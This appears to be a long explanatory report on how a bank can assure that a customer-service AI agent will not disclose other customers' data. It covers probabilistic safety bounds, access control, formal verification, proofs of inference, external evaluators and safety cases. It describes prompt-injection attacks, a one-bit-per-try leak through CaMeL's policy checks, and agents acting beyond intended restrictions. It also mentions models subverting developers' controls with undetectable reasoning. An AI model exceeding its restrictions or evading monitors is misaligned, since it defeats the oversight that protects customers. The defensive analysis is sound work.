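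*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* searches the same kind of tree but bounds the failure probability only from below, so it can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe. It steers the search toward harmful branches with activation steering, as Angell and colleagues did, and adds up the original model's probabilities for the harmful replies it finds. Poor steering lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Once a partial reply is harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful. In the example, it could find the balance and prove a failure probability of at least 3%, but it could not prove the upper bound of 7% because it doesn't count the replies that pass.

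### Results on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open models, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to bring out bad behavior, so the results don't describe ordinary use. They called a prompt "risky" if BEAVER proved that more than 10% of the model's replies would fail, and "safe" if it proved that at least 90% would pass. The rest were undecided. The table gives the results for toxic text and insecure code.

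| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that samples whole replies and adds up their probabilities, with fewer runs of the model.

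The third task is the closest to the bank's problem. Each prompt lists five names with their email addresses, taken from a public archive of Enron company emails, and then a sixth name. A reply fails if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses. Because the prompts were a random sample, Wadhwa and colleagues could combine the proofs with a Clopper-Pearson interval. For every model, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky.

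BEAVER is much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe enough for the bank. Suppose the bank drew 300 messages at random from its logs and BEAVER certified them all as safe. By the rule of three, up to 1% of messages could still be unsafe, and each safe message could still fail up to 10% of the time, so the certificates would be consistent with more than a million disclosures a year.

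Setting a stricter threshold than 90% would help only if BEAVER could resolve far more of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, an average of 22% was left unresolved. The search stopped when each unfinished reply had a probability below 0.001, but many such replies can add up to a large total. To save memory, the tool also skipped unlikely tokens at each expansion that together held up to about 1% of the probability, or sometimes more. It counted them as unresolved, which keeps the bounds sound but makes a bound of one in a billion unattainable with those settings. Lowering the stopping point to one in a billion could require expanding up to a billion unfinished replies at each length.

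The replies were also short, at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. A bank's agent writes much longer replies and may reason for thousands of tokens first. For two reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed it, so the result again depended on a sample. Even when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the checker, BEAVER proved the answer risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Reading an agent's reasoning therefore does not replace checking its reply.

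BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so a vendor that rents a model through an API usually can't use it. Its bounds cover sampling at temperature 1 but no other decoder settings. They also apply only to the weights it examined, so the bank needs separate evidence, perhaps cryptographic, that those weights produce its replies.

### A proof is relative to its checker

No formula fully defines "harmful" or "discloses personal data". Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this for harmfulness, and add that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. They therefore used checkers from existing benchmarks. For toxicity, the checker was another neural network, and a reply failed if its score reached 0.5. BEAVER proved how often replies would reach that score, which may differ from how often a person would find them toxic.

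The email task has a much clearer rule, but the rule is still incomplete. A checker that searches for exact addresses would pass a reply that spelled one out as "jane dot smith at enron dot com" or revealed Jane Smith's salary. Even with a correct proof that it never outputs a listed address, the model could still disclose personal data in every conversation.

The bank's rule is harder to write down, because whether a reply is a disclosure depends on who receives it. Telling a customer "The balance is $2,000" is a disclosure if the account is her neighbor's but not if it is her own. BEAVER's checker reads only the reply, so the bank would need a different checker for each conversation, with access to the customer's identity and records. Each checker would also have to fail "I can't discuss Mr Smith's mortgage with you", which reveals that he has one, but pass "I can't discuss other people's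 accounts". A language model could probably make that distinction most of the time, but the proof would then depend on that model's accuracy, because any disclosure it missed would count as a pass.

A more precise specification is easier to prove but may cover less of what the bank cares about. An agent could satisfy the rule "No reply contains a 12-digit account number other than the customer's own" and still reveal every balance in the bank. The bank should read the specification before the proof and have its compliance officers try to write a reply that discloses confidential information without violating the specification. If they can do this in an afternoon, the proof is of little use, even if its mathematics is sound.

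### The argument over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proof to become the normal standard for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers provide a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that tests cannot cover everything a capable system might do in new situations, whereas a proof covers every situation the model describes. The guarantee can be absolute or can be a limit on the probability of harm.

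An AI system could submit a program or plan with a proof that it is safe, and a small, trusted checker could reject anything without a valid proof. The approach therefore doesn't always require analyzing billions of weights. Andric describes an older technique for ordinary software, *proof-carrying code*, that works this way. The computer that receives the code checks the proof before running it, so its owner doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the code.

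Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof concerns a mathematical model, and that the most important threats involve biology, machines and people, which nobody can model accurately enough. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the state of the world precisely and keep inspecting it. He also doubted that AI would make such proofs much easier in time to help.

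The competition gives some reason to question that last doubt. A small team built Vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, with no incorrect results. AI can clearly make verifiers easier to build. But Vibecheck solved only 111 of the 200 problems on small vision transformers, so proofs about large language models are not yet feasible. Even with a better verifier, someone would have to decide what to specify.

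Dickson's objection about modeling the world is strongest against proofs of claims such as that an AI system will never help cause a pandemic. It is weaker for the bank, because much of the relevant world is a database in which each record has a known owner. The bank's bigger obstacle is the specification, if it covers what the agent writes. A rule about what the agent may fetch is much easier to state: the record's owner must be the logged-in customer. Engineers can prove that ordinary software enforces this rule without proving anything about the model.

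## Blocking the action outside the model

An agent that has no tool for closing accounts can't close one, whatever the model writes. This kind of "never" claim is the strongest because it depends on ordinary software rather than token probabilities. It also holds against attackers and hidden triggers.

Many agents lack this protection. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose rules appear only in the model's instructions. The tools accept any correctly formatted call, so if the model overlooks a rule and cancels a non-refundable booking, the cancellation goes through without an error message. A vendor that says "the agent isn't permitted to do that" may mean only that the model has been instructed not to do it.

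### Tools, credentials and payment limits

If the bank's agent only answers questions, the simplest restriction is to give it no tool for moving money and no credentials for the payment system. If the agent does need a tool, separate software can check each call before it runs. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes one such product from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The product is a gateway that compares every call with rules stored outside the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

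Spending limits need careful wording. Suppose the bank lets the agent transfer up to $5,000 a day for a customer, and the agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, but a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives this example and points out that the two rules differ by one word.

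The total also has to cover the right period and account. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the running totals in its product restart from zero with each new session. A customer who opened ten chats could therefore move up to $50,000. The payment system is a better place for the limit, because it can count every transfer from an account, whichever chat requested it.

### A database session for one customer

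The bank can't take away the agent's access to account records, but it can give each conversation a database session that reads only the signed-in customer's rows. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains how this widely used open-source database does it. An administrator writes a condition, for example that the name on the row must match the current user, and the database skips every row that fails it. If the agent requests Mr Smith's balance while another customer is signed in, it gets the same empty result as if he had no account.

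Let $D_c$ be the signed-in customer's records, and let $D_o$ and $D_o'$ be any two versions of everyone else's. If the database is the agent's only source of customer data, then for every message $x$ and reply $y$

$$P(y \mid x, D_c, D_o) = P(y \mid x, D_c, D_o')$$

Computer scientists call this property *noninterference*. The agent can still write anything, but what it writes can't depend on other customers' data. If a customer asks about Mr Smith's mortgage, the agent might reply, "I can't discuss Mr Smith's mortgage with you." It would be just as likely to give that reply if he had no mortgage, so the customer learns nothing from it. The agent might also invent a balance for him, which would be a bad error but not a leak.

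Disclosure from that database now depends on ordinary access control, and PostgreSQL's documentation lists several ways it can fail. Superusers always bypass the row rules, and a table's owner normally does too, so the rules have no effect if the vendor connects the agent through an administrator's account. The customer's identity has to come from the bank's login system, because an agent that could set the identity itself could choose Mr Smith's. Checks for duplicate entries also ignore the row rules, so if the agent tries to register an email address that is already in use, the resulting error reveals that the address belongs to a customer. A rule that looks up permissions in a second table can briefly use an old value, so someone who has just lost access may still see a new record.

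### The paths that remain

Other customers' data can also reach the agent without coming from that database:

| Path | How the data gets through | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | The agent saves notes in one customer's chat and reads them in another's | Separate memory for each customer |
| Logs | The agent searches old conversations or tool calls for a solution | No access to other customers' logs |
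| Caches | Software stores one customer's answer and reuses it for another | Storing each answer under the customer's identity |
| Other tools | A document search runs with a staff member's permissions | The same per-customer rule in every tool |
| Misidentified customer | The login system connects the chat to the wrong profile | Better identity checks |
| The model's weights | The vendor trained the model on old customer chats | Removing customer data before training |

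A customer's own records can contain other people's data, such as the name and account number of someone who paid her. Schedule B has to specify whether showing her those details counts as a disclosure.

The total failure rate is at most the sum of the rates for each path. Lowering the database's rate, even to zero, therefore helps only until another path causes most of the failures. If the login system picks the wrong profile once in 10 million conversations, the bank should expect one disclosure a year, 100 times its limit, even with a perfect database rule.

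Ordinary software can also fail for many customers at once. On March 12, 2026, an overnight change to the mobile apps of Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, introduced a fault in the code that fetched transactions. Customers who requested their transactions within a fraction of a second of each other could see one another's. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds admits coding fault exposed customer transactions* reports that up to 447,936 customers may have seen other people's transactions or had their own shown to others. Reuters reported that the exposed data included national insurance numbers. Neither report mentions an AI agent.

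Tests with one customer at a time would never have revealed that fault. The bank should send requests from two fictional customers at the same moment, under heavy traffic, and repeat the test after each software change.

### Restricting what the model can write

The bank can also restrict the form of the agent's output. An engineer writes a grammar, which defines the valid strings, and the decoder gives zero probability to any token that would break it. This guarantees the form but not the content, because a grammar that allows dollar amounts also allows Mr Smith's balance. In a stricter design, the model chooses among, say, 200 approved replies, and ordinary software fills in names and amounts from the customer's own session.

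Even a choice between two replies can carry information. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a balance below $1 million to the cent, since they can distinguish about 134 million values and there are only 100 million possible balances. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak of this sort in CaMeL, a system for protecting agents. Each attempt reveals one bit about a secret, depending on whether CaMeL's rules block it, and a program that keeps retrying can recover the whole secret. Restricting output is therefore safest when the model never receives the secret.

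### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Agents read text that nobody at the bank has checked, such as uploaded statements and payment references. An attacker can hide an instruction in that text, hoping the agent will obey it. This attack is called *prompt injection*. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that current model designs can't fully prevent it, because instructions and data pass through the same internal representations.

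Engineers can separate the two outside the model. In the *dual-LLM pattern*, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text but can only return values, such as the amount on an invoice. CaMeL labels each value with its source and checks the labels before a tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injected instruction can then change a value but can't direct the planning model. A wrong value can still do harm, so the bank might forbid transfers to any account number that came from an uploaded document.

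Labels are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues show that a program can copy a secret yes-or-no fact by changing a variable in one case but not the other. CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the variable changes, so in the other case a variable that reveals the secret is still labeled public. Garby and colleagues built their own system and used the proof checker Lean to prove a form of noninterference for every program written in its language.

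On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Even a correct proof about labels doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because someone still has to decide which data to label and what each tool may accept.

### Checking the rules with a solver

Access rules are small enough to verify completely, unlike the large models in the previous section. Suppose the bank's software allows a request if the record belongs to the signed-in customer or the session has a "joint account" flag. An engineer can use a solver, a program that looks for values that meet a set of logical conditions, to search for an allowed request by someone who doesn't hold the account.

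The solver finds such a request. A customer's session gets the flag from the account she shares with her husband, and she then asks for Mr Smith's record. Once the engineer ties the flag to a single account, the solver proves that no such request exists for any combination of customer, record and flag.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compares this method with common alternatives on 832 sets of clinical rules, of which 612 violated a stated safety property:

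| Method | Violations found, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests of each rule set | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Random tests found every violation that needed at most four conditions or patient visits to line up, but only 36% of those that needed twelve. GPT-5.5 did as well as the solver, so a buyer can't conclude that solvers find more faults than the best models. The solver does give stronger evidence, because its answer covers every input to the rules. GPT-5.5 made 612 detections without a miss, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to about one such violation in 200.

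The benchmark deserves some caution. Its researchers all work at Waymark, a company that provides medical and social services, and they used a language model to write the code and a first draft of the paper. The rule sets are synthetic and were small enough for the researchers to find the right answers by exhaustive search. The paper says Qwen missed ten violations but lists only six wrong "safe" verdicts and no abstentions, which doesn't add up. The researchers also found and fixed a bug that made their verifier report a rule set as safe when the solver had run out of time.

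They also tested the method on three published medical guidelines. When they left one blood-test threshold out of a guideline for infants with fever, the solver found a case in which the faulty rules would have sent a 22-day-old home. The solver could find the error because the researchers had stated the safety property separately from the rules. If the bank makes the same mistake in both, the proof will succeed even though the rule is wrong.

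*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that existing systems usually have a model translate written policies into formal rules, without checking the result. The bank's compliance officers should therefore review the formal rules themselves.

Rules about sequences of actions are harder to verify. InfoQ reports that AWS's formal analysis doesn't cover rules that refer to an agent's earlier actions. *Tether* (2026) describes a checker for such rules, which tries either to prove that no sequence of actions, however long, can reach a stated bad outcome, or to find a sequence that does. For the bank, the bad outcome could be the agent reading another customer's record and then sending a message.

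### Results with customer-service agents

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked agents' tool calls against formal rules for retail, airline and telecom service. They proved in Lean that the checker applies the rules correctly. The checker also blocks a call if the evidence it needs is missing. Across 1,390 simulated conversations with five Qwen models, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, while guarded agents made none. The blocked calls included 268 involving something the customer didn't own, which is close to the failure the bank fears.

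The zero holds partly by definition, because the same rules determine which calls are forbidden and which are blocked. A model that judged conversations against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of unguarded conversations and 6.5% of those in which the checker also explained its refusals. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements missing from the formal rules. The guarantee also holds only if every important call goes through the checker and the checker receives accurate facts.

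Rules on tool calls don't cover harm in the reply itself. In another benchmark, attacks meant to cause such harm succeeded in 41.0% of unguarded customer-service and travel conversations and 30.2% of guarded ones. If the bank's agent has another customer's data in its context, a rule on tool calls won't stop it from typing the data into the chat.

Permitted actions can also add up to a prohibited result. Suppose a bank's agent is allowed to check whether a payee's name matches an account number, to prevent misdirected payments. A customer who tries enough numbers with Mr Smith's name can find out that he banks there. The bank could limit the number of checks, but the limit has to apply to the total across all of the customer's chats.

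### Filters and lost usefulness

A filter can check free text for disclosures, but *Agent Safety* points out that most such guardrails are probabilistic, typically language models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes content filters that work at the same gateway as fixed rules, so the bank should ask which of a vendor's "policies" are fixed rules and which are content filters.

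If the agent leaks once in a million conversations and a filter misses one leak in 1,000, the two together would meet the bank's target of one in a billion. This assumes the filter does no worse on the kinds of leak the agent actually produces. To confirm that miss rate, the filter would have to catch all of 3,000 planted disclosures. If it also wrongly blocked one reply in 1,000, the bank would lose 50,000 good replies a year.

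Fixed rules can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. When Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access in the second benchmark they used, success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where few tasks required changes, success stayed at about 75%.

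The bank's rule should prevent less legitimate work than that, because most customers need only their own records. The exceptions include executors and people who manage a relative's money. If one conversation in 50 concerns someone else's account, staff may have to handle 200,000 conversations a year. The bank could instead let the agent read accounts that a customer has documented authority over, but the access rule would then depend on the records of that authority, and a wrong entry could cause a disclosure.

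In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents had acted beyond the restrictions the companies intended, so a vendor's claim that a boundary exists needs its own evidence. The bank can ask for a list of every tool and credential the agent can use, including those it could obtain through another tool, and the database permissions of the account the agent connects with. The bank should also have a red team attack the boundary using a test agent that deliberately requests other customers' records. The database should refuse all of these requests.

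## Whether the evidence describes the system delivered

Suppose the vendor's file on version 4.1 contains 300,000 clean test conversations, a red-team report, and a solver's proof of the database rule. All of this evidence can be accurate and still mislead the bank, because the bank may receive a different system from the one tested or see only the favorable results.

### The same weights, prompt, tools and settings

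The evidence covers one combination of model weights, system prompt, tools and their permissions, retrieval rules, filters, decoder settings and serving software. Vendors usually keep that combination fixed through *version pinning*, in which the contract names an exact version of each item, not a label such as "latest", and the vendor can't replace one without notice. For files, the test report can list *hashes*, short codes that change if even one character of the file changes. A bank that runs the agent on its own machines can compute the hashes itself and compare them with those in the report.

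A model's name isn't precise enough to identify the system tested. Vendors often *quantize* a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted the open model Qwen2.5-32B to whole-number arithmetic with 8-bit weights. On a standard set of texts, the converted model's most probable next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. If a vendor tested one version and delivered the other, the test record would describe a different system from the one the buyer received.

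### What an update does to an old record

Suppose the vendor replaces version 4.1 with 4.2. Let $\delta$ be the probability that 4.2 makes a disclosure in a conversation that 4.1 would have handled safely. Then

$$p_{4.2} \le p_{4.1} + \delta$$

The old record bounds the first term, but only new evidence can bound $\delta$. If the vendor runs both versions on the same $n$ conversations and 4.2 makes no disclosure, $\delta$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. But those tests alone give the same bound on the failure rate of 4.2, so the old record adds nothing.

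Evidence gathered before a change to the system keeps its value only if engineers can show that the change doesn't affect disclosures. Limits outside the model have a practical advantage here. A proof of the database rule doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it still applies after a change of model. It no longer applies if a new tool reads records by another route.

The bank therefore needs enough notice to repeat the tests, and the option to stay on the old version until the tests are finished. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not be able to offer this option, because the model's developer can retire the old version. Urgent security fixes can't wait for the tests, so the bank could let the vendor install them at once, on the understanding that the old claim lapses until someone has tested the new version.

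### Proof that a stated model wrote the reply

When the vendor hosts the model, the bank can't hash the weights. It receives only text, which doesn't reveal which model wrote it. Solberg's system, Sable, lets the vendor attach a cryptographic proof:

1. The developer publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short code that in practice fits no other weights.
2. The bank sends its prompt with a random number of its own, which helps determine the decoder's random choices. The vendor then can't generate several replies to the same request and keep the one it prefers.
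3. The vendor returns the reply, with a proof that the committed weights produce exactly that reply from that prompt and those random choices.
4. The bank checks the proof, without needing the weights or rerunning the model.

The proof requires a calculation with exactly one right answer. Ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on how the server groups requests, so Solberg converted the model to whole-number arithmetic. The vendor would have to test and serve the converted version.

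On one GPU, proving Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. Across the three models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens. Each proof took up 106 to 477 MiB, and checking it took 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. If the bank's conversations averaged 4,096 tokens, proving all 10 million would cost about $640,000 a year and occupy 29 such GPUs full time.

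Spot checks are far cheaper. The bank could pick 300 finished conversations at random and demand a proof for each, for about $19 in total. If all 300 pass, the rule of three puts the share of replies from any other model below 1%. The check would expose a vendor that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but probably not a vendor that does so once in 10,000 conversations.

Sable suits only models with public weights, because anyone can reconstruct the weights from about 19,000 proofs. The bank must also see the whole prompt, since the check fails if the vendor has added a hidden system prompt. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, and its proofs take up about 19 MB. But by default each proof checks only one token, and a reply that the vendor cut short passes as if it were complete.

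Another approach is faster but checks less of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the vendor commits to all of the model's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a full calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking one path can miss tampering elsewhere, so the bank would have to repeat the check. For full proofs, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that memory capacity becomes a limit on what a system can prove before data movement becomes a limit on its speed.

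None of these proofs shows that a reply is safe. The prompt includes whatever the tools returned, so if a faulty search put Mr Smith's balance in it, a reply disclosing the balance would still come with a valid proof.

### Results that the bank never sees

A vendor can deliver exactly the system it tested and report nothing false, yet still leave out unfavorable tests. Suppose it pays five firms to examine the agent, and each has an even chance of finding a disclosure. The chance that at least one firm finds nothing is 97%, and the vendor can send the bank that firm's report alone. The vendor can also choose a report's scope after seeing the results. If it tested ten kinds of disclosure and found failures in two, it can report a clean result on the other eight.

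To prevent this, the vendor can register its test plan in advance, as Kaur recommends, and later account for every run. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 show that a large developer can work this way. The bank can also ask for a list of all outside assessments of the agent, including any the vendor stopped early or can't share.

Confidentiality clauses may limit what outside testers can disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never made payment depend on the results. But readers of the published reports couldn't tell whether OpenAI had refused to approve others.

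### What outside assessors may see and publish

In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get "employee-like" access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require redactions.

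In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them described their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
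|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, on company equipment | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
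| Other limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | Nothing learned from talking to employees, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company request a delay in publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a bank that signs during the delay would learn about the flaw only after signing.

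All three assessors have the right to tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. Without these statements, readers could not tell how differently redactions affected the two reports.

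White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, defended the redactions in a letter to a House of Commons committee, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that removing it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment.

Critics consider OpenAI's terms too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic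 made the same point about standards in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

These assessments mostly concern the developers' models during training and internal use, and none tests a bank's agent with the bank's tools. They can still cover things a customer cannot inspect. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, as on the model itself. For its own purchase, the bank could hire an assessor directly and insist on access to raw transcripts, no veto for the vendor, and a public or private statement of everything withheld.

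### A safety case for the bank

Even complete and honest evidence needs an argument that connects it to the claim. Engineers call this a *safety case*, a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The bank's would have to show that the chance of a disclosure in the coming year is at most 1%. In a short version, an assessor might break the argument into four claims and estimate the probability that each is false:

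| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The database gives the agent only the signed-in customer's records | Solver's proof of the rule; refused requests in the red-team test | 0.5% |
| Other customers' data can't reach the agent another way | List of tools, caches and memory; tests with simultaneous customers | 4% |
| The login system connects every chat to the right customer | Login tests and error records | 3% |
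| The bank is running the system that the evidence describes | Hashes, permission settings and a log of changes | 0.5% |

If all four claims are true, the agent can't disclose another customer's data. The chance of a disclosure is therefore at most the sum of the doubts about the claims, 8%, even if the doubts are related. That limit is eight times the bank's target. More work would help most on the second and third claims, which account for seven percentage points, while perfecting the database proof would remove only half a point.

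A claim may also leave some risk even if it is true. If the claim allows a risk $r$ and the assessor's doubt about it is $d$, then

$$P(\text{disclosure}) \le (1-d)\,r + d$$

An assessor who is 95% sure that the year's risk is at most 1% can guarantee only that it is at most about 6%. Most of that 6% comes from doubt about the argument, so lowering $r$ would barely help. Herd and colleagues are studying how confidence in the parts of an argument combines into confidence in the whole. Someone still has to judge the doubts in the table, and another assessor might reasonably put the second at 10%.

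OpenAI began moving toward safety cases in 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. These safety cases concern OpenAI's own risks, so a bank that buys an agent built on an OpenAI model still needs a safety case for its own.

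### Evidence with a shared weakness

Vendors often offer several modest pieces of evidence and suggest that together they are strong. Suppose three test programs each have a 10% chance of missing a fault in the agent. If they miss it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%.

Now suppose all three use the same grader, and there is a 5% chance that the grader can't recognize the kind of disclosure that the fault causes. In that case every program misses it. For each program's overall miss rate to be 10%, its chance of missing the fault when the grader works must be about 5.3%. The chance that all three miss it is then

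$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 5.01\%$$

This is 50 times the figure for independent programs, and adding more programs with the same grader could not lower it below 5%. Having people read a random sample of conversations would help more than adding a fourth program. Test programs can also share a set of templates, a simulated records tool or a mistaken definition of disclosure, so the safety case should list what each piece of evidence depends on.

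Apollo's work at OpenAI involves a similar dependence. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that it hasn't occurred in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, clean results on the second and third are much weaker evidence, because the evaluators might have missed the behavior in both settings. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports concern that limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definite finding.

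### When clean use counts as testing

Once the agent is live, its conversations have the right mix of inputs by definition, and there is no test for it to recognize. After six months the vendor might report 5 million conversations and no known disclosures. If reviewers would have caught every disclosure, that record would imply fewer than about six failures a year.

But most disclosures would probably go unnoticed. The customer whose data leaked never sees the chat, and the customer who received it may not notice or may not report it. If only one disclosure in 50 led to a complaint, 5 million conversations would provide only as much evidence as 100,000 tests, and the bound would be 300 disclosures a year. A grader that read every conversation and caught 90% of disclosures would lower the bound to about 7 a year. The bank can measure the grader's catch rate by planting disclosures, as in testing.

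A vendor may instead advertise "no incidents at 200 companies". Without the number of conversations, this puts no bound on how often the behavior occurs. The other companies may use different tools or have no way of noticing a leak. Incidents may also go unreported if there is no process for reporting them. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was only then rolling out a new process for staff to report safety issues. A clean incident log deserves less weight if it predates such a process.

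Updates also divide the record. If the vendor changes the agent every month, each version handles only about 830,000 conversations. Even with perfect detection, a month without a disclosure gives an upper bound of 36 disclosures a year. Customers can pool their records if they run the same version for similar purposes. With perfect detection, 300 banks of this size could confirm the one-in-a-billion target in a year. If only one disclosure in 50 were detected, it would take 15,000 banks.

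Use with no reported failures can therefore count as testing if the version didn't change, someone logged the number of uses, and the bank knows roughly how likely reviewers were to catch a failure. The vendor also has to choose the period in advance, because otherwise it could start counting the day after its last incident and always have a clean record.

The incident log should also include attempts that the software blocked. Suppose the database blocked 40 requests for other customers' records in one month. No records were disclosed, but the bank now knows that the agent tries to read other customers' records and that the database rule stops it. The bank should check that rule again before approving the next update.

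## Warranties and other contract promises

The vendor will know more about the agent than the bank does, however carefully the bank checks the evidence. The bank can draw on that knowledge by asking the vendor to pay if a disclosure happens. This could be written as a *warranty*, a contract promise about the product that gives the buyer a remedy if the promise is broken. A warranty moves some of the loss to the vendor, and it may reveal how likely the vendor thinks a disclosure is. It doesn't show that the agent is safe, because a vendor can sign one without running any tests.

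### Five terms that are easy to confuse

| Term | Effect | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The vendor promises a fact about the product and owes a remedy if it is false | "The agent will not disclose one customer's data to another" |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays when someone else makes a claim against the buyer | Mr Smith sues the bank, and the vendor pays the lawyers and the award |
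| Service credit | The vendor takes a set amount off a later bill | 10% off the next monthly fee |
| Fixed damages | The parties agree in advance what a breach costs, so the buyer needn't prove its loss | $1 million per disclosure |
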